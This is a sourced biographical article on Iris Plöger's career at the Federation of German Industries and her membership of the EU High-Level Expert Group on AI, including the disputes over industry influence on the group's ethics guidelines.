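# Iris Plöger: career at the Federation of German Industries (BDI)

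## From competition lawyer to head of department, 1971 to 2017

Iris Plöger (born in Hamburg in 1971) is a German lawyer who spent more than twenty years at the Federation of German Industries (BDI), the umbrella body for the country's industrial associations. She joined its law department in 2004, became head of its digitalisation department in 2015 and was promoted in April 2017 to the small group of salaried managers who run the organisation. A year later the European Commission appointed her to its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a panel of outside advisers. She has since left the BDI's management and does not appear on its organisation chart of 18 March 2026 (BDI, 2026).

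Her post mattered for German policy on AI because the BDI tries to influence almost every law that affects industry, and its work on AI fell within her area. Falling Walls' *Iris Plöger*, a short profile for a Berlin science conference, lists digitalisation and innovation first among her responsibilities in 2025. In a paper that October, the BDI (2025) commented on Germany's draft law to implement the European Union's AI Act. The contact for the paper worked in the digitalisation and innovation department. The BDI wanted parliament to pass the law quickly to give companies legal certainty, and it wanted the rules to be harmonised and lean.

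In an earlier paper the BDI had opposed a separate EU directive on liability for harm caused by AI, arguing that there was no gap in the law for it to fill. The EU had just widened and tightened its product liability rules to cover software and AI, and member states had until the end of 2026 to write those rules into national law. German tort law, which lets people sue for damage outside any contract, applied alongside them. Claimants would also find it much easier to get information about the AI system that had harmed them. The two papers give a fair idea of the work Plöger's job involved, but neither is evidence of what she herself thought or wrote.

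### What the BDI is and who runs it

The BDI began as a committee for the economic affairs of industry, which representatives of 32 business associations and working groups founded at the Excelsior Hotel in Cologne on 19 October 1949. According to the BDI's history of its presidents, four federal ministers came to the evening reception. The BDI's members are still associations. A car manufacturer, for example, belongs to the association of the automotive industry, which belongs to the BDI.

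German law requires lobbying organisations to describe themselves in a public register. The BDI's entry of 6 May 2026, in the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), gives two figures for the BDI's membership. In the description of its work, the BDI counts 38 sector associations, which together represent more than 100,000 companies with about eight million employees in Germany. In the field for the number of members, it gives 33, as of 1 January 2026. The second figure is probably better because it is dated, while the first is in a general mission statement that the BDI may not have revised.

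The same entry puts the permanent staff at about 170 and lists offices in Berlin, Brussels, Beijing and Washington. The BDI reported that in 2024 it spent between 7.81 and 7.82 million euros on lobbying and had the equivalent of 43.39 full-time employees working on it. That would be about a quarter of the staff if the headcount was similar that year.

Two different groups lead the BDI. The first consists of elected office-holders, most of them company executives or heads of member associations. A general assembly of the members elects the president. Below the assembly is the Vorstand, which consists of the president, the vice presidents and the chairs of the member associations (or a permanent stand-in from the same association's board). According to the BDI's *Board of Directors*, the Vorstand handles everything that the law or the bylaws do not reserve for another body, and it adopts the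 guidelines for the BDI's work. It also elects fifteen members of the Präsidium, or presidential board, six of whom must come from associations that had no seat there in the previous term. According to the BDI's *Presidential Board*, the Präsidium directs the content of the BDI's work as a whole.

Plöger joined the other group, the Hauptgeschäftsführung. These are the salaried managers who run the staff from day to day under a Director General. The BDI's older English pages use "Executive Board" for the Hauptgeschäftsführung, but its newer ones use the same term for the elected Vorstand. From here on, "executive board" always means the salaried managers.

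The Director General links the two groups by also sitting on the Präsidium. Its membership list for 2017 and 2018 included the heads of Siemens, Daimler and Deutsche Telekom, but only one of the BDI's own managers, the outgoing Director General Markus Kerber. Plöger was not on it. An ordinary member of the executive board therefore had considerable influence over the staff's work but no automatic vote in the bodies that set the BDI's political line.

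The BDI's member associations develop its positions through committees. In a guide to these committees, the BDI (2021) counted 17, including three shared with the employers' confederation BDA, and more than a hundred working groups and ad hoc groups that supported them. Only the member associations may name committee members, and each association, whatever its size, may send up to three people to any committee. Executives from the electronics company Pepperl+Fuchs and Nokia's German network business jointly chaired the committee on the digital economy, telecommunications and media, which had a working group on artificial intelligence and autonomous systems. The committee's managing director was Thomas Koenen, who headed the BDI's digitalisation and innovation department.

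Koenen's double role is the best available clue to what Plöger did when she ran that department's predecessor. A BDI department head manages a team of policy officers and, under the 2021 arrangement, also keeps a committee of outside experts working towards a position that associations with different interests can accept. It seems likely, though not certain, that the BDI combined the two jobs in the same way in 2015.

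### Kiel, Freshfields and the law department

The main source for Plöger's career before 2016 is *Iris Plöger*, a short CV on the website of her employer, the BDI. According to it, she was born in Hamburg and studied law in Kiel and the United Kingdom. The CV omits her schooling, names no British university or degree, and gives no dates for this period. She then worked as an academic assistant at the Institute for Economic and Tax Law of Kiel's Christian Albrechts University.

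Plöger passed the second German state law examination, which follows a period of practical training and qualifies candidates to practise as attorneys or become judges. From 2000 she worked at Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer, an international law firm, where she specialised in IT law and competition law, which covers cartels, mergers and the abuse of market power. She stayed about four years, if she went directly from the firm to the BDI.

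In 2004 she joined the BDI's law department. The CV has nothing more on the next eleven years, the longest stretch of her career before she joined the executive board, not even a job title, a subject or a law that she worked on. The Falling Walls profile goes from "an international corporate law firm" to her time as head of department, with only a remark about international experience in between.

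In March 2009, the department's law and insurance section commented on a government bill to amend the Federal Data Protection Act and regulate data protection audits. According to the BDI's *Stellungnahme zum Regierungsentwurf der Novelle des BDSG* (2009), several serious data protection breaches had come to light in the preceding months and had prompted the government to push for reform. The BDI welcomed modernising the law in principle. Plöger was at the BDI at the time, but nothing in the statement connects her with it, and the contact address belongs to a colleague, F. Richter.

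The statement makes her next move look less abrupt, because a lawyer in that department could have spent years on data and technology without working in a unit with "digital" in its name. The 2021 guide supports this, since it lists a working group on the data economy under both the BDI's legal committee and its digital committee. But it is not known whether Plöger herself had worked on such questions before 2015 or had mostly done competition law.

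In 2015 she became head of a department called Digitalization and Industrial Value Chains. That March the BDI had published *The digital transformation of industry* (2015), a study that called for concerted European action, with harmonised regulation and a communications network without gaps. It also urged companies and governments to take a serious part in setting global technical standards. The study sets out the BDI's programme on digitalization at about the time she took charge of the subject. Her name does not appear on the study's page, and it may have come out before she started, since the CV gives only the year of her appointment.

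By the following year, Plöger headed the department under a new name, Digitalization, Innovation and Healthcare. "Healthcare" translates *Gesundheitswirtschaft*, the health economy, which includes pharmaceutical companies and makers of medical equipment. The BDI does not explain the change. It may have merged two departments, moved a few subjects around or given Plöger a larger job, and the CV fits all three.

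A CV of this kind is good evidence for posts and dates. An employer knows when it hired someone and what it called her department, and it has little reason to get either wrong. In 2016 the BDI also gave her age as 44, which fits a birth in 1971, and repeated the year she joined and the name of the department. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the documents all come from the BDI, and the Falling Walls profile may well rest on text the BDI supplied. The CV also has a small flaw. It records her move to the executive board but still describes her in the present tense as head of the department, which she left in 2017 according to the Falling Walls profile.

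The CV does not show whether Plöger changed any of the BDI's positions, how much of the department's work was her own, or why her superiors promoted her twice in three years.

### The nomination of 2016

The second promotion came as part of a nearly complete change in the BDI's leadership. On 13 June 2016 Ulrich Grillo, president since 2012, proposed Dieter Kempf as his successor, and the vice presidents backed the choice unanimously. Kempf had run DATEV, a Nuremberg software company with about 7,000 employees, for almost twenty years, and had been president of Bitkom, the association of the IT and telecommunications industry, from 2011 to 2015. His candidacy centred on digitalisation, which he told the BDI (2016) he wanted to make a great success for Germany. Grillo said that Kempf had already been advising him on it for months.

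The BDI also announced changes to its salaried leadership, in an undated notice that must fall between Kempf's nomination in June and mid-August. Kerber would step down as Director General on 31 March 2017 and wanted to return to the IT industry. Grillo nominated Joachim Lang to replace him, with the vice presidents' approval. Lang, a lawyer with a doctorate, had managed the Berlin office of the energy company E.ON since 2007. Before that he had coordinated European policy in the Federal Chancellery and had worked for more than six years for the leadership of the Christian Democratic parliamentary group. Holger Lösch was to become deputy Director General, Stefan Mair was to stay on the executive board, and Dieter Schweer was to leave it at his own request on 15 August 2016.

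Plöger's nomination takes up two sentences of this notice. The vice presidents had agreed to nominate her to the executive board from 1 April 2017. She was a fully qualified lawyer who had been at the BDI since 2004 and headed its department for digitalisation, innovation and healthcare. Grillo praised Lang for his connections in politics and business, and Kempf looked forward to working with him, but the notice quotes neither man on Plöger.

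The BDI published nothing that shows why it promoted Plöger, but there are three possible reasons, and more than one may apply. Its next president came from the software industry and had made digitalisation his cause, so the BDI may well have chosen her because she was the manager in charge of digitalisation. It also had a seat to fill. Going by the names in the notice, the executive board had four members before the changes (Kerber, Lösch, Mair and Schweer) and would have four afterwards, with Lang replacing Kerber and Plöger replacing Schweer. Plöger had also worked at the BDI for twelve years, and it may have wanted an insider alongside a Director General from outside.

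On 28 November 2016, the general assembly elected Kempf by secret ballot and appointed Lang as Director General, with Lösch as his deputy. The BDI (2016) listed Plöger's rise to the executive board in the headline block of that day's press release, below the three men. Lang joined the executive board on 1 December and spent four months alongside Kerber before taking over. Kempf took office on 1 January 2017. Plöger remained head of her department over the winter and started in her new post on 1 April, the same day as Lang and Lösch.

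## On the executive board: responsibilities and departure, 2017 to 2026

According to the 2025 Falling Walls profile, which gives the fullest list, Plöger was responsible for digitalisation, innovation, healthcare, law, competition and consumer policy. The profile dates from eight years after she started, and the BDI did not specify her subjects when it announced her promotion in 2016.

Those six areas correspond to three departments on the BDI's organisation chart of October 2025. Thomas Koenen headed Digitalisation and Innovation; Niels Lau headed Law, Competition and Consumer Policy; and Rabea Knorr headed Health Industry. Plöger was thus in charge of three of the BDI's sixteen departments, a total that includes internal ones such as communications and human resources.

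She already knew much of this work. Her department had covered digitalisation, innovation and healthcare in 2016. The BDI later divided these subjects between Koenen and Knorr, probably by 2021, when Koenen's department no longer had healthcare in its name. Plöger had also practised competition law before 2004 and had started at the BDI in its law department. She may have been responsible for law, competition and consumer policy from April 2017, or she may have taken them over from a colleague later.

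In April 2017 Plöger sat on the executive board with Joachim Lang, Holger Lösch and Stefan Mair. By 2021 Mair had left and Wolfgang Niedermark had joined. In 2022 the president and vice presidents unanimously chose Tanja Gönner, a former minister in the state government of Baden-Württemberg, as the next Director General, according to the BDI's announcement. By October 2025 Plöger and Lösch were the only members of the April 2017 board still serving.

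### What the job involved

The BDI does not seem to have published a job description for its executives, but a member of the executive board in Plöger's position would normally set priorities for her departments, settle disagreements between them and approve important papers before they went to a ministry or parliament. The contact for the BDI's October 2025 paper on Germany's AI Act bill was Polina Khubbeeva, who worked in Koenen's department, and Plöger was the executive above Koenen. It is not known how closely Plöger herself read such papers.

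Putting the digital and legal departments under Plöger made sense for AI, because one executive could settle a common position on questions that involved both. The BDI's objections to a separate AI liability directive, for instance, were based on product liability and tort law.

Executives also had to keep the member associations involved, because the BDI relies on their experts to work out its positions. Plöger and her three colleagues signed the foreword to the BDI (2021) guide to its committees, encouraging existing and prospective members to take part and offering to answer questions themselves. Executives also speak for the BDI in the press and at events, as Plöger did on AI.

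### Her entry in the lobby register

The BDI has been in the Bundestag's lobby register since February 2022. Its entry of 19 December 2025 lists Plöger among 132 people who lobbied parliament and the government directly for the BDI.

Her name comes third, after Lösch and Niedermark, but the names are not listed by rank, since Gönner, who was in charge of all three, is 62nd. Gönner joined the BDI after its first entry in the register, so the order may partly reflect when the BDI added each name. The total is slightly too high because seven vice presidents appear twice, and the list contains 125 different people.

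The people on the list range from policy officers to the president. They include Khubbeeva, Koenen and Plöger, so for the AI Act the list covers every staff level from the contact for the paper to the responsible executive. It does not show how much lobbying each person did. The BDI reported lobbying equivalent to the work of about 43 full-time employees in 2024, and most of the people on the list probably spent only part of their time on it.

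For some of them, the entry also lists recent jobs with members of parliament, parliamentary groups or ministries, but it lists none for Plöger, which fits her career at a law firm and the BDI.

The register has a separate heading for legal representatives, who can act for the association in law. In December 2025 the BDI listed only elected office-holders there, namely its president, Peter Leibinger, and nine vice presidents. It did not list Plöger, Gönner, Lösch or Niedermark, who were all salaried managers.

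The BDI also declared 75 policy fields in which it lobbied, including digitalisation, data protection, healthcare, competition law and consumer protection. It listed 158 specific legislative projects and named the ministries or members of parliament that received its papers on them. But it did not link the projects to individual lobbyists, so the register does not show which laws Plöger worked on or whom she met.

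### When she left

Plöger probably left the executive board between 19 December 2025 and 18 March 2026. The dated records are as follows:

| Date | Record | Plöger |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | Bundestag register | Listed, among 131 people |
| October 2025 | BDI organisation chart | Member of the executive board |
| 9 December 2025 | Bundestag register | Listed |
| 19 December 2025 | Bundestag register | Listed, among 132 people |
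| January 2026 | CV on the BDI website | Member of the executive board |
| 18 March 2026 | BDI organisation chart | Absent |
| 6 May 2026 | Bundestag register | Absent, 130 people listed |
| 20 August 2026 | Bundestag register | Absent, 132 people listed |

The end of this period is more certain than the beginning. The BDI is unlikely to have left an executive off the March chart by mistake, because the chart sets out its new structure. By May, the BDI had also revised its list of lobbyists, removing five names, including Plöger's, and adding three.

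Her presence on the list in December is weaker evidence, because people can stay on it after leaving office. Dieter Kempf, who became president in 2017, was still listed in December 2025, although he was no longer president or a vice president. Plöger could therefore have left her post shortly before 19 December. The January copy of her CV adds little evidence, because the BDI had not kept that page up to date.

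No version of the register from between 19 December and 6 May has been found, so the register cannot narrow the dates further. If she left within this period, she had been on the executive board for somewhere from eight years and eight months to just under nine years. The records do not show when her employment at the BDI ended, and it may have continued after she left the board.

### The new structure

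The BDI reorganised its departments at about the same time. Its AI Act paper of 10 October 2025 still came from the digitalisation and innovation department. On 20 January 2026 Michael Dose (2026), a BDI staff member, commented on a bill to implement the EU's Data Act, which regulates data access and use. His statement, for a hearing of the Bundestag's digital committee, came from a division called "Innovation, Sicherheit und Technologie" (innovation, security and technology). The reorganisation had therefore begun by then, perhaps before Plöger left the board.

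The BDI said on its website that it adopted the new structure because faster technological change and a more complex economy called for more connected thinking and cooperation across fields. The explanation is very general and does not mention the executive board.

The BDI's organisation chart of March 2026 lists three executives, Gönner, Lösch and Niedermark, and no fourth. By then, ten divisions had replaced the sixteen departments, and seven of the divisions had two heads. The chart groups the work under three headings: cross-cutting functions; technology and Germany as a business location; and Europe and international affairs.

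All three of Plöger's departments disappeared in their old form:

- Digitalisation and innovation went into the new division for innovation, security and technology. Koenen ran it jointly with Matthias Wachter, whose previous department had covered international cooperation, security, raw materials and space.
- Law joined tax in a division under Heiko Willems, who had run the Brussels office, and Monika Wünnemann, who had headed the tax department. Lau moved to the "Justitiariat", the BDI's in-house legal office. Competition and consumer policy were no longer in the name of any division, though the law and tax division probably took them over.
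- Healthcare no longer had a division of its own. Knorr became joint head of the Europe division with Fabian Wendenburg, who had been in charge of mobility and logistics.

Most heads of department stayed. Of the seventeen people who ran a department or the Brussels office in October 2025, sixteen headed a division in March 2026. The seventeenth, who had headed the department for medium-sized and family businesses, was still on the BDI's list of lobbyists in May. Plöger was the only one of the four executives to leave.

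The BDI's Brussels staff divide their work in the same way. The BDI's page for the Europe division lists one representative for innovation, security and technology, and others for tax and law. None of the titles shows which executive took over Plöger's subjects.

Lösch may have taken over at least some of them. In 2026 he gave the BDI's press statement on negotiations between the European Commission, Parliament and member states over changes to the AI Act. He argued that the EU too often regulated industrial AI as if it were a consumer application. A robot manufacturer, for example, could have to test and document the same machine twice, under product safety law and under the AI Act. Lösch wanted the EU to exclude AI applications from the AI Act if machinery law already covered them, and to give companies longer to adapt.

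Lösch's statement went further than the BDI's paper of October 2025. The paper dealt with how Germany should apply the Act, whereas Lösch wanted to change the Act itself. The BDI's general aim in both was harmonised rules with as little extra work for companies as possible. Lösch's role here has limited significance, since a deputy Director General can speak for the BDI on any important subject.

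In 2016 the BDI announced that two of its executives would leave. No similar announcement about Plöger has turned up, nor has any record of a later post. The documents show that she left the board and that the BDI reorganised her departments at about the same time, but not whether the two were connected.

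## The EU expert group on AI and her public statements

Plöger had been on the executive board for just over a year when the European Commission appointed her to its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) in June 2018. The Commission had published its AI strategy that April and wanted outside advice on how to carry it out. The group's main tasks were to write ethics guidelines for the people who develop and use AI and to recommend policies and investments.

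The European Commission invited applications to the expert group on 9 March 2018 and closed them a month later. It planned for no more than 30 members, according to its *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*. But it received nearly 500 applications and appointed 52 experts from academia, business and civil society, whom it announced on 14 June in *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). The group first met on 27 June. Its chair was Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive who also sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP.

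Members were unpaid, apart from travel expenses, and the Commission expected four to seven meetings a year. The group could only advise, and the Commission stated in the call that the group's work would not bind it to any particular follow-up.

### Plöger's seat

Two lists of the AI HLEG's members include Plöger. A blog post, *europa.eu AI* (2018), reproduces the Commission's web page on the group as it stood on 20 July 2018. The page lists her post at the BDI. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, dated 18 December 2018, are better evidence because they are on a Commission website. They end with a list of the members who prepared them, which includes "Iris Plöger, BDI".

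The Commission's call offered applicants three kinds of membership:

- **Type A:** individuals in a personal capacity. They had to act independently and in the public interest, and to declare their interests so that the Commission could check for conflicts.
- **Type B:** individuals who represented an interest common to several organisations. They were not supposed to speak for any one of them.
- **Type C:** organisations, such as companies, universities, trade unions and business associations. Each nominated a representative, whom the Commission could refuse.

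The Commission could also add public bodies, which did not have to apply.

Neither list gives Plöger's category. The Commission promised to publish this information in its register of expert groups, but EU Monitor's copy of the group's entry, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), includes only the group's mission and tasks.

She most likely represented the BDI as a Type C member. The application form had a box for trade and business associations, and the Commission judged organisations partly on the seniority of the person they proposed. Type B is also possible, because an umbrella association represents its members' shared interests. Type A seems unlikely, since a salaried executive of a lobbying organisation would have struggled to show she had no conflict of interest.

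The "BDI" after her name in the December list does not show whether she represented the federation, because the list gives an affiliation for almost everyone, including the professors. The July page does not show this either. It gives only Plöger's name and job title, but it does the same for Lorena Jaume-Palasí, who represented an institutional member, AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making.

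As the BDI's representative, Plöger would have been there to argue for German industry, whereas a member serving in a personal capacity had a duty to set aside an employer's interests.

The group's membership had already begun to change by December 2018, when the list had 51 names. Jaume-Palasí and the members from BMW and the French company Sigfox had left, and people from Airbus and the consumer organisation ANEC had joined. Plöger was therefore a member for at least most of the first six months, when the group was drafting its guidelines. It is less clear whether she stayed until the group finished its work in July 2020.

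The finished texts do not show whether Plöger wrote parts of them, argued against them or did very little. Under the AI HLEG's *Rules of Procedure of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a separate working group prepared each of the two main texts, and the whole group could then comment before adopting it. Members were to decide by consensus as far as possible. If they voted, a simple majority was enough, and outvoted members could attach a summary of their reasons. Their discussions were confidential.

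### What the group produced

The group received more than 500 comments on its draft guidelines and presented the final version on 8 April 2019. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), AI is trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust. "Robust" means technically reliable, taking into account the social setting where people use the system.

The guidelines turn this into seven requirements for AI systems: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. The draft had ten, but the group merged several, such as robustness and safety, and added societal and environmental well-being, which had not been a separate requirement.

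The expert group drew up a list of questions to make the requirements usable in practice. In the draft, developers had to ask themselves who would be accountable if something went wrong, whether a self-learning system had a "stop button", and whether people would know that a decision came from an algorithm. Organisations tried out a revised list between June and December 2019, and the group published the final version in July 2020 as a checklist for self-assessment. Neither the guidelines nor the checklist was legally binding.

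The second main text, the European Commission's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, contains 33 recommendations to the EU and its member states. The group presented it on 26 June 2019, the same day it began the trial of its checklist, as Inside Privacy's *Two New Developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* reported. It aimed to make Europe more competitive in AI while protecting the people AI affected. Three members of the group had founded an organisation called ALLAI, whose *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* highlights some of the stricter proposals, such as an EU ban on scoring individuals on a mass scale and a call for governments to refrain from disproportionate surveillance.

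Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a seat on the group, welcomed the proposed ban but disliked the text as a whole. In *More big words on AI, but where are the actions*, it objected that the overriding aim was to get companies and public authorities to use as much AI as possible, as soon as possible, and that this took priority over precautions for human rights.

The Commission then extended the group's mandate by a year. According to the Commission, the group used that year to produce the checklist and a paper on how to apply the recommendations in the public sector, healthcare, and manufacturing and the internet of things. Healthcare and manufacturing were close to Plöger's work at the BDI, but that does not show that she worked on the paper.

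The Commission has credited the group's seven requirements with guiding its later legislation on AI. But EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) reported that the Commission had used only five of the seven in its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The Commission considered environmental and social well-being too vague for a legal act.

### The dispute over industry's influence

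Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, was its best-known critic. He described the drafting of the guidelines to the journalists Klöver and Fanta in *No red lines*, an article AlgorithmWatch published in English translation.

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning researcher at the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for defining "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out. They held several workshops and produced a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. According to Metzinger, industry representatives then pressed for the term "red lines" to be removed, and neither it nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text. He later told EUobserver that Ala-Pietilä had instructed him to remove the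 word "non-negotiable", and that industry representatives had threatened to leave if it stayed.

Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Klöver and Fanta that industry members had played down the risks of AI. She singled out Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology association DigitalEurope, who declined to comment. Pachl also considered the group "too industry-dominated". She argued that SAP was in effect represented three times, through its own employee, through DigitalEurope and through Ala-Pietilä.

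A similar argument could apply to Plöger's seat. Bosch and Bayer had their own people in the group, and Plöger's employer represented German industry as a whole. But neither article mentions Plöger, so they don't show whether she took a side on the red lines.

Klöver and Fanta counted 23 people from companies among the group's 52 experts, or 26 with the lobbying associations, which is half. They found only four experts in ethics. EUobserver also counted 26 business representatives, but out of 56 members, perhaps because it included people who had left and their replacements. Industry had close to half the seats on either count, and the main disagreement was over whether that was too many.

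It probably mattered more than usual because the group worked by consensus, which allows a few determined members to hold up a text. If Metzinger's account of the ultimatum is right, the companies did not need a majority to get their way.

His account comes from one side of a confidential discussion, and other details suggest that the dispute was not simply between industry and everyone else. Bergmann, who helped to draw up the red lines, worked for a company. The group also cut a section on the long-term risks of AI, such as systems that become too intelligent to control, after two professors, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if it stayed in. The ban on mass scoring, one of Metzinger's red lines, came back as a recommendation less than three months later.

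At a conference covered in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation*, Metzinger said the guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated" but still the best in the world. He worried more about what he called "ethics washing", in which companies prolong debate about ethics to delay binding laws, and he wanted rules that a court could enforce.

Other members disagreed about whether the selection had been fair. Bonefeld-Dahl called the group "very diverse". Thiébault Weber, who represented the European Trade Union Confederation, told EUobserver that six people from civil society were far too few and that nobody knew the criteria for choosing members. The second complaint goes too far, since the Commission had published its criteria in the call, but they were broad and left officials plenty of room to decide the balance. EUobserver also reported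 that internal documents showed an earlier plan with more people from civil society and fewer from companies.

The Commission told the European Parliament on 17 January 2022 that the group's final membership was 50, with 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies (Breton, 2022, *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*). It said it had tried to replace members who left with people of a similar background.

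Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, defended the number of companies in the group. He said the group had to advise on investment and the use of AI as well as ethics, so the Commission needed businesses of different sizes from different sectors. That is a reasonable argument for inviting a carmaker, a bank and a start-up, but a weaker one for inviting associations such as DigitalEurope and the BDI, which represent businesses rather than build or use AI. Breton did not discuss the associations separately or mention the red lines in his answer.

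### What Plöger said about AI

An undated article on the website of Hannover Messe, an industrial trade fair, reported Plöger's view that Germany was in danger of falling behind the United States and China in AI. She argued that German basic research was strong but that "far too little account is still taken" of its findings. She wanted politicians to act urgently to help research results reach industry and to support AI start-ups.

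She also called for more money for research and development, preferably in cooperation with other EU countries and the Commission. She saw Europe's strengths as its companies, its single market and "the Franco-German engine". The English quotations may be translations rather than her exact words.

The article calls Plöger a member of the executive board, so she made the statement in April 2017 or later. It puts private investment in AI in Europe at "only" 2.4 billion euros, compared with a considerably higher figure in North America. Because the European total is so small, the statement probably dates from her early years on the board. The article does not give the year of the figure or make clear whether it came from her or from the BDI. The figure is part of the history of the debate and does not show what companies invest in AI now.

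Her article described a shortage of private money, but most of what she asked for was up to governments. The two were linked by the BDI's belief that public support programmes would persuade companies and investors to spend more of their own money. That may be true, but the article offers no evidence for it and does not say how much governments should spend or which programmes they should expand.

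The consultancy Roland Berger supported part of her case. It had studied AI start-ups and found that almost 40 per cent were in the United States, according to Hannover Messe. It recommended more investment in young companies, help for people with AI skills, and a Europe-wide legal status for start-ups.

The expert group shared these concerns, since half of its task was to advise on policy and investment. But the resemblance does not show that any of the 33 recommendations came from her, because many people in European industry and politics wanted more money for AI at the time.

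The reported comments concern investment and research, not how strictly the EU should regulate AI. The BDI addressed regulation in an unsigned article, *EU rules for artificial intelligence*, soon after the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. The federation welcomed the idea of sorting AI applications into risk classes but considered the definition of "high-risk" too broad, because it would put heavy requirements on low-risk industrial uses and deter smaller companies and start-ups. It also wanted the EU to go further with regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out new products under official supervision.

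The article does not quote Plöger, and its contacts were Stefanie Ellen Stündel and Polina Khubbeeva. The BDI's later demands for changes to the Act also appeared under other people's names. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, Khubbeeva and Pühl asked for a twelve-month delay to two of the Act's transparency rules, and in 2026 Lösch argued for exempting industrial machinery.
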